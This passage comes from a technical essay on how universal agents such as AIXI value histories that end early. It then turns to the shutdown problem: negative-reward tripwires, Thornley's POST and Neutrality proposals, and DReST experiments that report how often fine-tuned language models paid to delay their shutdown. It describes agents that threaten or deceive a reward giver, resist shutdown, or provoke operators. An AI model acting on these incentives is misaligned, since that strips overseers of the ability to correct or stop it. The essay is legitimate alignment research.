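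Now suppose that a first symbol of 1 pays 0.5, and that the agent assumes it will carry out its own plan in the missing half, so only the symbols are unknown. The worst outcome in the missing half is then 0.4 if the agent plans to take the sure payment and 0 if it plans to bet.

| | Sure payment | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first symbol | 0.425 | 0.25 |
| After a 0, with the semimeasure updated | 0.4 | 0.5 |
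| After a 0, with every distribution updated separately | 0.4 | 1/6 |

This time the agent plans to take the sure payment, but updating the semimeasure makes it switch to the bet. Updating every distribution separately keeps the agent to its plan here, but made it abandon its plan in the earlier version.

Infra-Bayesianism has an update that keeps the agent to its original plan. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this update and presents a first working agent for small problems. When an observation rules out part of the future, each distribution in the set keeps the probability it gave to the observation, and the agent adds an offset for the value it would have received in the part that was ruled out. After a 0, the sure payment's value under a distribution $p$ is therefore still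 $0.4\,p(0)+0.5\,p(1)$. The minimum over the set is still 0.425 for the sure payment and 0.25 for the bet, so the agent chooses the sure payment, as it planned.

The trade-off is that payments the agent can no longer receive affect its choice. In both versions of the example, the agent has seen a 0 and has the same options, yet it bets if a 1 would have paid nothing and takes the sure payment if a 1 would have paid 0.5. Someone who thinks a choice should depend only on what can still happen will see this as a defect, while someone who judges whole plans will think consistency requires it.

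Wyeth and Hutter avoid the conflict in another way. They state that a policy which maximises the pessimistic value at the start remains optimal at every later time, except with probability 0. If another continuation were better after a history of positive probability, substituting it would have improved the original plan. This argument works because their rule assigns each finite history a fixed utility, whatever the agent's plan. In the example, an ending before the first symbol counts as 0 under both plans, since the agent might have bet and lost. At the start, the bet is worth 0.25 and the sure payment 0.225, so the agent prefers the bet, and it still does after seeing a 0.

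The agent thus gets no credit for planning to play safe in the part of the future that its beliefs leave open. The consistency doesn't depend on pessimism, since any rule that gives each finite history a fixed utility is consistent for the same reason, whether that utility comes from the worst continuation, the best or a mixture.

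## Writing a utility for every finite history

The iterative, recursive and pessimistic rules each use a formula to calculate the utility of a finite history. A designer can also write these utilities down directly, and the most general agent that Wyeth and Hutter define works this way. The designer chooses the utility function $u$ in the general value formula for both finite and infinite histories. The agent then follows the policy $\pi$ with the highest value under $P^\pi$, the measure determined by $\pi$ and the universal mixture. This is ordinary von Neumann-Morgenstern expected utility, with an early ending as one possible outcome. The percepts no longer need to contain rewards.

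Suppose an agent guards a building. The utility is 1 if the alarm never sounds, and $1-2^{-t}$ if it first sounds at step $t$. The pessimistic rule gives a history that ends after $n$ quiet steps a utility of $1-2^{-(n+1)}$, because the alarm might have sounded at the next step. A designer who thinks the alarm would never have sounded can assign that history a utility of 1 instead.

### Earlier utility functions for AIXI

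Researchers first gave AIXI a utility function because they worried that an agent would manipulate the source of its rewards. Heinisch (2012), in the online post *Universal agents and utility functions*, imagines an agent that receives a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. A clever enough agent might threaten or deceive Bob, or replace him with someone more compliant. Heinisch therefore removes the rewards and lets the designer assign a utility to every history up to a finite horizon that may change from step to step.

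The formula sums only over programs that keep producing percepts until the horizon. A program that stops earlier contributes nothing, so an ending has utility 0, as under the iterative rule. If all the designer's utilities lie between 1 and 2, an ending is therefore the worst outcome, but subtracting 3 from each of them makes it the best.

Wyeth and Hutter also cite a variant that Alex Mennen proposed in the same year, in which the utility depends on the environment's program and the agent's actions. The designer can then value events that the agent never perceives. The version for an endless future assumes that the program answers every action, so it leaves the utility undefined when the program stops answering. A designer could fill this gap by giving one value to a program that describes the agent's destruction and another to a program stuck in a search, which a utility on histories does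 not allow. But no algorithm can identify all the programs that get stuck.

Hibbard (2012), in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, defines a utility between 0 and 1 for every finite history and calculates the value of a history $h$ recursively:

$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_a v(ha), \qquad v(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, and $\rho$ gives the probability of the next observation $o$. The agent collects $u(h)$ whenever its history passes through $h$, whether or not the history continues, so $u(h)$ is not a separate utility for ending at $h$. An ending adds nothing further, as under the recursive rule.

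Hibbard also suggests replacing the mixture with the single most probable program that uses a fixed amount of memory, such as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. These models always supply another observation, so the agent does not need to value histories that end early. A computer can find the most probable model by exhaustive search, because there are finitely many to check. Hibbard's prior penalises length so strongly that no program longer than a lookup table of the history so far can be more probable than that table. However, the agent no longer considers every computable environment.

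In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), the computer scientist Laurent Orseau describes an agent with a different kind of utility. It needs no teacher or reward and aims only to explore its world. One version maximises expected surprise, where the surprise of a percept with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits.

Missing probability can mislead this agent. Leike gives an example in which it prefers an action $\beta$, worth 0.5, to a more informative action $\alpha$, worth about 0.432. The same figures arise if the agent gives weight 1/2 to each of two hypotheses:

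- After $\alpha$, the first hypothesis predicts percept 0 with probability 0.1, and the second predicts percept 1 with probability 0.1. The rest is missing.
- After $\beta$, both hypotheses predict percept 0 with probability 0.5, and the rest is missing.

In the mixture, each percept after $\alpha$ has probability 0.05, so the expected surprise is $2 \times 0.05 \times \log_2 20 \approx 0.432$. For $\beta$ it is higher, at $0.5 \times \log_2 2 = 0.5$, even though any percept after $\alpha$ would show which hypothesis is true and a percept after $\beta$ would not. The ending itself adds no surprise, but the missing probability makes the percepts that do arrive look more surprising. An agent that instead maximises the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the hypotheses values $\alpha$ at 0.1 bits and $\beta$ at 0, so it chooses $\alpha$.

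In the post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth says that his paper with Hutter seems to be the first general and rigorous treatment of the subject. That looks right for histories that end early, since earlier proposals either gave them a value by default or left their value undefined.

### Continuity and the existence of a best policy

Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous. This means that for any endless history, the utilities of all finite and infinite histories that share its first $n$ steps approach its utility as $n$ grows. This limits the designer's freedom, because a history that ends very late must have almost the same utility as one that continues from the same steps forever.

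The recursive rule meets this condition because the rewards after a late ending would have had little weight. The iterative rule violates it by giving every ending the value 0, however late, even if the endless history is worth 1.

Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example of a single undiscounted payment of $1-1/t$ for acting at step $t$, waiting one more step always pays more. An agent that always chooses the option with the higher possible payment waits forever and earns nothing. The utility is discontinuous because histories in which the agent acts later and later approach the history of endless waiting, but their utilities approach 1, while endless waiting has utility 0. With the discount weights $2^{-t}$, acting at steps 1, 2 and 3 would be worth 0, 1/8 and 1/12, and step 2 would be the best time to act.

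The values assigned to endings can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and can end its history whenever it likes, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 to every ending. Ending after $n$ steps is worth $2-2^{-n}$ and never ending is worth only 1, so the agent always does better by ending one step later. A fixed penalty of 1 for every ending also breaks continuity, but a best policy still exists if the rest of the utility is continuous, because never ending is worth more than a very late ending.

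Wyeth and Hutter only indicate why continuity guarantees a best policy. With finitely many actions and percepts, the argument runs as follows:

1. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a depth $n$ such that any two histories with the same first $n$ steps differ in utility by at most $\varepsilon$. If there were no such depth, Kőnig's lemma would give an endless history that violates continuity.
2. Two policies that act alike for the first $n$ steps therefore have values at most $\varepsilon$ apart.
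3. Take a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum. There are only finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many of these policies share one. Infinitely many of those also share their responses to every possible first percept, and so on. The shared choices define a new policy.
4. To any depth, the new policy acts like policies with values as close to the supremum as we like. By step 2, its own value equals the supremum.

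The third step uses compactness, the property that such a sequence always has a subsequence that converges. Wyeth and Hutter make a small mistake here. In the topology they describe, taken literally, the only open set containing the empty history is the whole space, so only constant utilities are continuous. Treating each finite history as an open set by itself fixes this and agrees with their formula for continuity.

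### Why the utilities must be bounded

The first step of that argument also shows that a continuous utility is bounded. Histories fall into finitely many groups according to their first $n$ steps, and within each group the utilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

Suppose a designer ignores this and gives a history that ends after $n$ steps the utility $n$, so that every extra step counts equally. Consider again the environments in AIXI's mixture that send the same percept $2^k$ times and then stop. A program can specify $k$ in roughly $2\log_2 k$ bits, so the environment for a given $k$ has weight at least a constant times $1/k^2$. It therefore contributes at least the same constant times $2^k/k^2$ to expected utility. Since $2^k/k^2$ grows without bound, from about 2,600 at $k=20$ to over a million at $k=30$, the sum over all $k$ is infinite. These environments do not depend on the agent's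 actions, so every policy has infinite expected utility and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considers utilities on endless sequences of percepts and proves that the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined under two assumptions. The first is that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a computable lower bound. The second is that a program can find beginnings of sequences that guarantee a utility above any given number.

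The proof uses the largest number that any of the first $j$ programs outputs before halting. As $j$ grows, this number exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. For each such number, de Blanc constructs an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then supplies percepts worth at least that much. The probabilities of these environments have a computable lower bound, so they can't shrink fast enough to offset the growing utilities, and infinitely many environments each add at least 1 to the expected utility. More experience doesn't help the agent, because all these environments fit its past percepts.

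If the utility is unbounded below, the same argument gives minus infinity or an undefined value. So a designer can't use penalties that grow without limit to express a strong aversion to endings.

Heinisch avoids the divergence by using a finite horizon and a finite set of percepts, so there are only finitely many histories to average over. The post also considers infinite utilities, in a number system with infinitely large and infinitely small quantities, and mentions someone who regarded every moment of not being alive as infinitely bad. An agent with that utility would rank its plans first by how much of the future it expected not to be alive for. AIXI's mixture always contains programs that stop, and two plans would seldom tie exactly on this measure, so ordinary rewards would hardly ever affect the agent's choice.

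### Giving an ending a value per step

A simple family of continuous utilities treats an ending as if the agent received a fixed amount $d$ at every later step. A history $x$ that ends after $n$ steps is then worth

$$u_d(x) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \gamma_k r_k \;+\; d\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

Setting $d=0$ gives the recursive rule, and setting $d$ to the lowest possible reward gives the pessimistic rule. Here the designer can choose any number for $d$, even one outside the range of possible rewards.

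In the risky-action environment, the safe policy A never ends and is worth 1 for every $d$. Policy B, which always takes the risky action, has a recursive value of 2/3. Its endings leave 2/3 of the total discount weight unused on average, so

$$V^B \;=\; \tfrac23 + \tfrac23\, d .$$

The agent takes the risk once $d$ exceeds 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every policy is worth 1.

How much risk the agent accepts depends on $d$. Suppose action 2 ends the history with probability $p$ instead of one half, and otherwise still gives a reward of 2. For $d$ up to 1, policy B is better than policy A when $p$ is below $1/(3-2d)$.

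| Value of an ending per step, $d$ | Risk per step below which the agent prefers policy B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 |
| $-1$ | 1/5 |
| $-10$ | 1/23 |
| $-100$ | 1/203 |

Adding the same constant to $u$ on every history, finite or infinite, does not change how policies rank. The probabilities under $P^\pi$ add up to 1, so every policy's value rises by that constant. For the family $u_d$, this means adding the constant to $d$ as well as to every reward. Changing only the rewards moves them relative to $d$, which is why the recursive agent, whose $d$ stays at 0, began to take risks when the designer lowered both rewards by more than 1/2. Keeping the original rewards and raising $d$ above 1/2 has the same effect.

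Wyeth and Hutter's definition allows only non-negative utilities, but this is no real restriction. A continuous utility is bounded, so the designer can always add a constant that makes it non-negative.

### When programs can no longer approach the value from below

The freedom to choose $d$ can cost the agent a useful guarantee. With discount weights that add up to 1, we can rewrite the value of a policy as

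$$V_d^\pi \;=\; d + \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma_k \sum_{h\,:\,|h|=k}\nu^\pi(h)\,\bigl(r_k(h)-d\bigr).$$

A program that approximates this value adds probability to each history $h$ as it runs, so its estimates of $\nu^\pi(h)$ never fall. If $d$ is less than or equal to every possible reward, every bracket is nonnegative, so the estimated value never falls either. If $d$ is greater than or equal to every possible reward, the estimated value never rises. If some rewards are above $d$ and others below it, the estimated value may move either way.

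A computable $d$ below every possible reward therefore causes no difficulty. The designer can add $d$ to the list of possible rewards, as a reward that never occurs, and the pessimistic rule then gives the same values.

When an ending is worth more than the worst continuation, the value is no longer the Choquet integral of a utility on endless histories, and the proof of Theorem 16, which shows that a program can approximate such integrals from below, no longer applies. For example, let $d = 1/2$, and let an environment run a program $q$ before its first percept. If $q$ halts, the environment gives a reward of 0 at every step, so the value is 0. If $q$ never halts, no percept arrives, so the value is 1/2. Approximating the value from below for every $q$ would therefore solve the halting problem.

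The recursive rule has the same defect when negative rewards are possible, because its zero is then better than the worst continuation.

If the rewards are bounded, near-optimal policies are still limit computable for any computable $d$, by the same argument as for the recursive rule. The designer loses only the guarantee that a program's current estimate is a lower bound, which is used in some proofs about computable versions of AIXI.

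### How a designer might justify a value

If an ending means that the agent's percepts really stop, $d$ expresses a preference. The designer can set $d$ to the steady reward that, if received forever, would be as good as an immediate ending. Take a space probe that normally earns 1 per step by collecting data. If nobody can replace it, $d$ might be 0. If a replacement would take over at once and earn 0.8 per step, $d=0.8$ is reasonable. With that value, the probe should accept a risk of up to 71 per cent per step in the risky-action environment.

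This method assumes that the missing probability stands for the loss of the probe. But AIXI might expect blank percepts and zero reward forever after the probe is destroyed. That is an endless history, so $d$ would have no effect. To make the agent indifferent between the two descriptions, the designer would have to assign 0.8 per step to those blank histories as well.

If missing probability only marks where the agent's predictions stop, $d$ is a guess about an unknown future rather than a preference about an event. The guess could be the lowest possible reward or, in line with the milder pessimism described earlier, an average outcome. To estimate that average, a designer could let an agent act at random for a trial period and use its average reward. But there is little reason to expect the trial to resemble what follows a history that the agent's programs fail to predict.

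A third approach is to choose $d$ for the behaviour it produces. To make the agent refuse risks above one in 1,000 in the risky-action environment, the designer would set $d=-498.5$. With the same $d$, the agent would accept a risk of almost 1 per cent if the risky action gave a reward of 11 instead of 2. Such a large penalty also magnifies the effect of probability losses unrelated to danger. If programs stuck in a search make up 0.1 per cent of the agent's prediction at some step, the value of continuing falls by about 0.5, half the value of a steady reward of 1.

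The agent can't learn from experience that $d$ is too high or too low, because it receives no percepts after an ending. Expected utility theory doesn't settle the choice either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that consistent preferences have a utility function, but any value of $d$ is consistent. Wyeth doesn't expect writing a utility function for AIXI that is both safe and useful to be easy, and says the paper doesn't address that problem directly.

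## Using the value of an ending to make agents accept shutdown

If an agent would lose reward when its history ends, it has a reason to stop its operators from switching it off. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down on request, doesn't try to prevent or cause the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. One proposed solution makes an ending attractive to the agent, and another removes its preferences about when its history ends.

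### A tripwire made of negative rewards

The first solution, which Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest, is to make all rewards negative. The recursive rule values an ending at zero, so the agent will shut itself down once it is able to, instead of improving itself further. This would act as a tripwire, a mechanism that shuts an agent down when it becomes dangerous. Existing tripwire proposals require designers to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and Martin and colleagues doubt that any such condition could withstand a sufficiently intelligent agent.

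For example, suppose an agent receives $-0.2$ at every step while it does its job. At any step it can instead try to end its history. The attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise gives a reward of $-0.5$. With discount weights $2^{-t}$, doing the job forever is worth $-0.2$, and trying at every step is worth $-0.5(1-p)/(1+p)$. The agent prefers to try when $p$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If the weights shrink by only a tenth per step, it prefers to try when $p$ exceeds about 13 per cent.

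Shutdown therefore depends on whether the agent can end itself, which may have little to do with how much harm it can cause. A weak agent that can reach its own off switch would shut down immediately, while a powerful agent with no way to end itself would keep running and have a reason to look for a way.

Martin and colleagues warn that such an agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. The agent has a reason to start a fire or provoke its operators if that is the surest way to end its history. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from restarting it, because more percepts would bring more negative rewards.

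*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that the agent in this result knows its environment. An agent that has to learn about its environment may give up too soon, because surviving a risk lowers its estimate of that risk. Suppose the agent in the example is 90 per cent sure that each attempt has an even chance of success, and thinks that otherwise attempts never work. Its estimate of $p$ is 45 per cent, so it tries. If it survives, the estimate falls to about 41 per cent, below the threshold of 3/7 (about 43 per cent). The agent then goes back to its job and never tries again, even if each attempt really has an even chance of success. Martin and colleagues prove in their paper that survival has this effect on an agent's estimate, but they don't apply it to the tripwire.

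The tripwire also depends on the value rule. The pessimistic rule, for example, would remove the agent's reason to end its history.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes the second solution in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). His agents predict complete trajectories, each of which ends in shutdown after some number of steps. The condition he wants to train into them is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two parts:

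- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

An agent in the real world rarely knows when shutdown will come, so it chooses between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. For example, resisting shutdown might give a 1 per cent chance of length 1 and a 99 per cent chance of length 2, while allowing it reverses those chances. These lotteries are same-length because both give positive probability to lengths 1 and 2 only. Thornley argues that competent agents always choose between same-length lotteries, because an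 agent that gave some length zero probability could never raise that probability by updating on evidence.

He extends POST to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. This step uses three further conditions, which he calls Negative Dominance, Acyclicity and Non-Arbitrariness. Under Negative Dominance, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Acyclicity rules out circular preferences.

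The next condition is that an agent with no preference between several lotteries prefers not to give up something it values to shift probability between them. For example, if a wheel will decide which flavour of ice cream you get, and you have no preference between the flavours, you wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

Together, these conditions imply what Thornley calls Neutrality. Take two same-length lotteries $X$ and $Y$, and let $X_l$ and $Y_l$ be what they give if the trajectory has length $l$. If $X_l$ is at least as good as $Y_l$ for every length, and better for some length, the agent always chooses $X$. The agent has no preference among the different $X_l$, so it has no reason to accept a worse result at some length in order to shift probability between lengths.

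Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer trajectory more likely.

| Option | Chance of length 1 | Paperclips at length 1 | Chance of length 2 | Paperclips at length 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

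An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because that gives it one more paperclip at either length.

### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't determine which option to choose when one is better at one length and worse at another. Suppose "exploit" earns \$1 at the first step and nothing later, while "invest" earns nothing at the first step and \$3 at the second. Exploiting is better if shutdown comes after one step, and investing is better if it comes after two.

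To decide such cases, Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries of each single length $l$ satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so a utility function $u_l$ represents them. He then adds three conditions:

- The Ramsey Yardstick puts the utilities for different lengths on one scale. A gain at length $l$ equals a gain at length $m$ if the agent is indifferent between a half chance of one and a half chance of the other.
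- Transitivity applies to the agent's preferences over all lotteries.
- Suppose two lotteries have the same probabilities of each length. The agent is indifferent between them exactly when it is still indifferent after mixing each, in the same proportion, with a third lottery.

Neutrality+ then says that for same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, the agent always chooses $X$ over $Y$ if

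$$\sum_l u_l(X_l) \;>\; \sum_l u_l(Y_l).$$

The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in this formula. If utility equals money, exploiting has utilities of 1 and 1 at the two lengths, and investing has utilities of 0 and 3. The sums are 2 and 3, so the agent invests. The proof works as follows in this example:

1. Worsen the investment slightly, from $(0, 3)$ to $(0, 2.5)$, and give each length probability 1/2. By Neutrality, the agent prefers the original investment to this new lottery.
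2. Move 1.2 units of utility from the second length to the first, which gives $(1.2, 1.3)$. By the Ramsey Yardstick, the agent is indifferent to this change.
3. The result is better than exploiting at both lengths, so the agent prefers it to exploiting, again by Neutrality.
4. By transitivity, the agent prefers investing to exploiting.

With more than two lengths, the second step may need several such transfers. The condition on mixtures ensures that the agent is indifferent to each one. If $X$ is already at least as good as $Y$ at every length, the result follows directly from Neutrality.

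The equal weights come from the choice of scale. A designer can make the agent act as if it had any fixed probabilities for the lengths by training it to value a dollar less at some lengths than at others. Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at each moment. If that chance is small, the person still makes long-term investments but sees no point in paying for protection. The agent can still have accurate beliefs about its influence on shutdown, because the rule only makes it ignore that influence when deciding what to do.

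### Training experiments

In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents towards POST with a reward called DReST. The agent faces the same task many times in a row. Its reward each time is its score divided by the best possible score for a run of the length it chose, multiplied by a factor that shrinks each time it has already chosen that length. The agent therefore does best by varying the length and performing well at each one.

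In the first experiment, agents collected coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button delayed shutdown. Cullen and colleagues measured how evenly the agents chose between shorter and longer runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. In grids they had not seen before, ordinary agents scored 0 and DReST agents scored about 0.75. The DReST agents also collected 74 per cent of the coins available in the run length they chose, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for ordinary agents.

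In the second experiment, Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on 2,048 written choices between shutdown times, then tested them on a new kind of choice, in which delaying shutdown had a downside. In one prompt, a case brief would score 3 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, with a 35 per cent chance of late shutdown. The model could raise that chance to 75 per cent, but both scores would drop by 2. Doing so would raise the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline.

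The table shows how often the models paid to influence shutdown after fine-tuning with an ordinary reward or with DReST. In the low-gain test, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, ordinary | Main test, DReST | Low-gain test, ordinary | Low-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
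| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

These are the results as corrected on 7 October 2026. Cullen and colleagues had found that the order of the options partly drove their earlier language-model results, so they repeated the experiment with larger models and randomised the order.

DReST seems to have taught the models something about shutdown in particular, rather than just making their answers more random. Randomness alone would only move the rates towards 50 per cent, and two models fell below that in the low-gain test. The models also still influenced shutdown in at least 94 per cent of answers when doing so improved the scores and required no sacrifice. Even so, all four models made a sacrifice to influence shutdown in about two thirds or more of their answers on the main test, whereas a fully neutral agent never would. The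 prompts also only described shutdowns, so the experiment doesn't show what a capable agent would do when facing a real one.

### What neutrality costs

A neutral agent can be reckless. In Thornley's example, working earns \$1 and stealing earns \$2, but stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1 to 99 per cent. If the agent avoids early shutdown, it earns another \$100. Stealing earns more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the agent steals, even though its expected earnings are then \$3, compared with \$100 for working. Thornley replies that the agent at least lets its operators shut it down, so they can retrain it to dislike stealing.

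Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion. Whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you don't pay your taxes, but not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers a similar objection in which a shady character asks for \$10 to protect your car. Whether or not you return to a smashed windshield, you would rather not have paid, but paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. Thornley replies that the argument against paying fails because you would rather pay and keep the windshield intact than not pay and find it smashed. His agent has no such preference between a long trajectory and a short one, so its reasoning is consistent. The agent's designer, however, may still care a great deal about which one occurs. Thorstad notes that the loss has no upper limit, since a longer trajectory could offer any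 number of extra coins. He also argues that existing work hasn't shown that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down, so the loss may not be worth accepting.

Another objection is that a neutral agent may still resist shutdown when survival is evidence of good prospects. Suppose that in the paperclip example, surviving after resisting would show that the agent is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at the second step. Resisting then gives 0 paperclips in the shorter history and 10 in the longer one, while allowing shutdown gives 1 and 3, so a Neutrality+ agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting and would probably fail. This reply seems plausible, but it depends on what the agent takes as evidence.

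The agent may also arrange in advance to resist shutdown only after good or bad news, which changes the average outcome at each length. Thornley expects such arrangements to be rare because they use up resources, and easy to notice because the agent won't spend resources to hide them. POST also doesn't guarantee that any new agents the agent builds will accept shutdown.

### Could the rule apply to missing probability?

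Thornley's agent predicts when each trajectory will end, whereas AIXI's hypotheses may simply stop. He doesn't discuss semimeasures, so his rule extends to them only by analogy. The measure $P$ gives the probability that a history has exactly $n$ complete steps, or never ends. A neutral version of AIXI could calculate a policy's expected return for each length and average the results with fixed weights $w_n$ and $w_\infty$:

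$$V^\pi_{\text{neutral}} \;=\; \sum_{n} w_n\, \mathbb{E}[u \mid n \text{ steps}] + w_\infty\, \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{endless}].$$

Ordinary expected utility would use the policy's own probabilities for the lengths as the weights.

In the risky-action environment, the history never ends under the safe policy A and almost surely ends under the risky policy B. An agent certain that it was in this environment would be indifferent between the policies and would choose at random. But AIXI's mixture also contains programs that stop after any given number of steps, or never, whatever the agent does, so every length has some probability under both policies. Suppose that the two actions still give rewards of 1 and 2 in those programs. A history of $n$ steps then has a return of $1-2^{-n}$ under policy A and twice that under policy B, and an endless history has a return of 1 or 2. Policy B is better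 at every length except zero, where the policies tie. The agent therefore takes the risky action at every step, however likely that action is to end the history.

An agent that rescales its predictions makes the same choice, but it plans as if its history will never end. The neutral agent can put some weight on early endings, so it won't always sacrifice early rewards for later ones.

Assigning a fixed utility to each finite history cannot reproduce the neutral rule in general, because the rule divides by the policy's probability of each length. The agent is therefore no longer guaranteed to keep to its plans. The rule can also be hard to compute, because if $w_\infty$ is positive, the agent needs the expected return on endless histories, which no program can approximate in general. A designer could avoid this by treating all histories longer than some fixed number of steps as having the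 same length.

A more basic problem is that missing probability doesn't distinguish shutdown from other endings. A robot that ignored its effect on every kind of ending might walk into traffic. Thornley avoids this by defining shutdown as the arrival of a specific signal. A robot that crosses a busy road without receiving the signal has not shut down, even if a car destroys it. If shutdown is certain to come after four steps, crossing might give an even chance of 4 units of utility or none, while waiting gives a guaranteed 3. The neutral robot waits because crossing has an expected utility of only 2.

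For AIXI, such a signal would be a percept, so a designer could measure a history's length by when the signal arrives. Histories that stop without the signal would then count as histories in which it never arrives, and the agent would still need a value for them. The agent could be neutral about the signal and use the recursive rule for every other ending.
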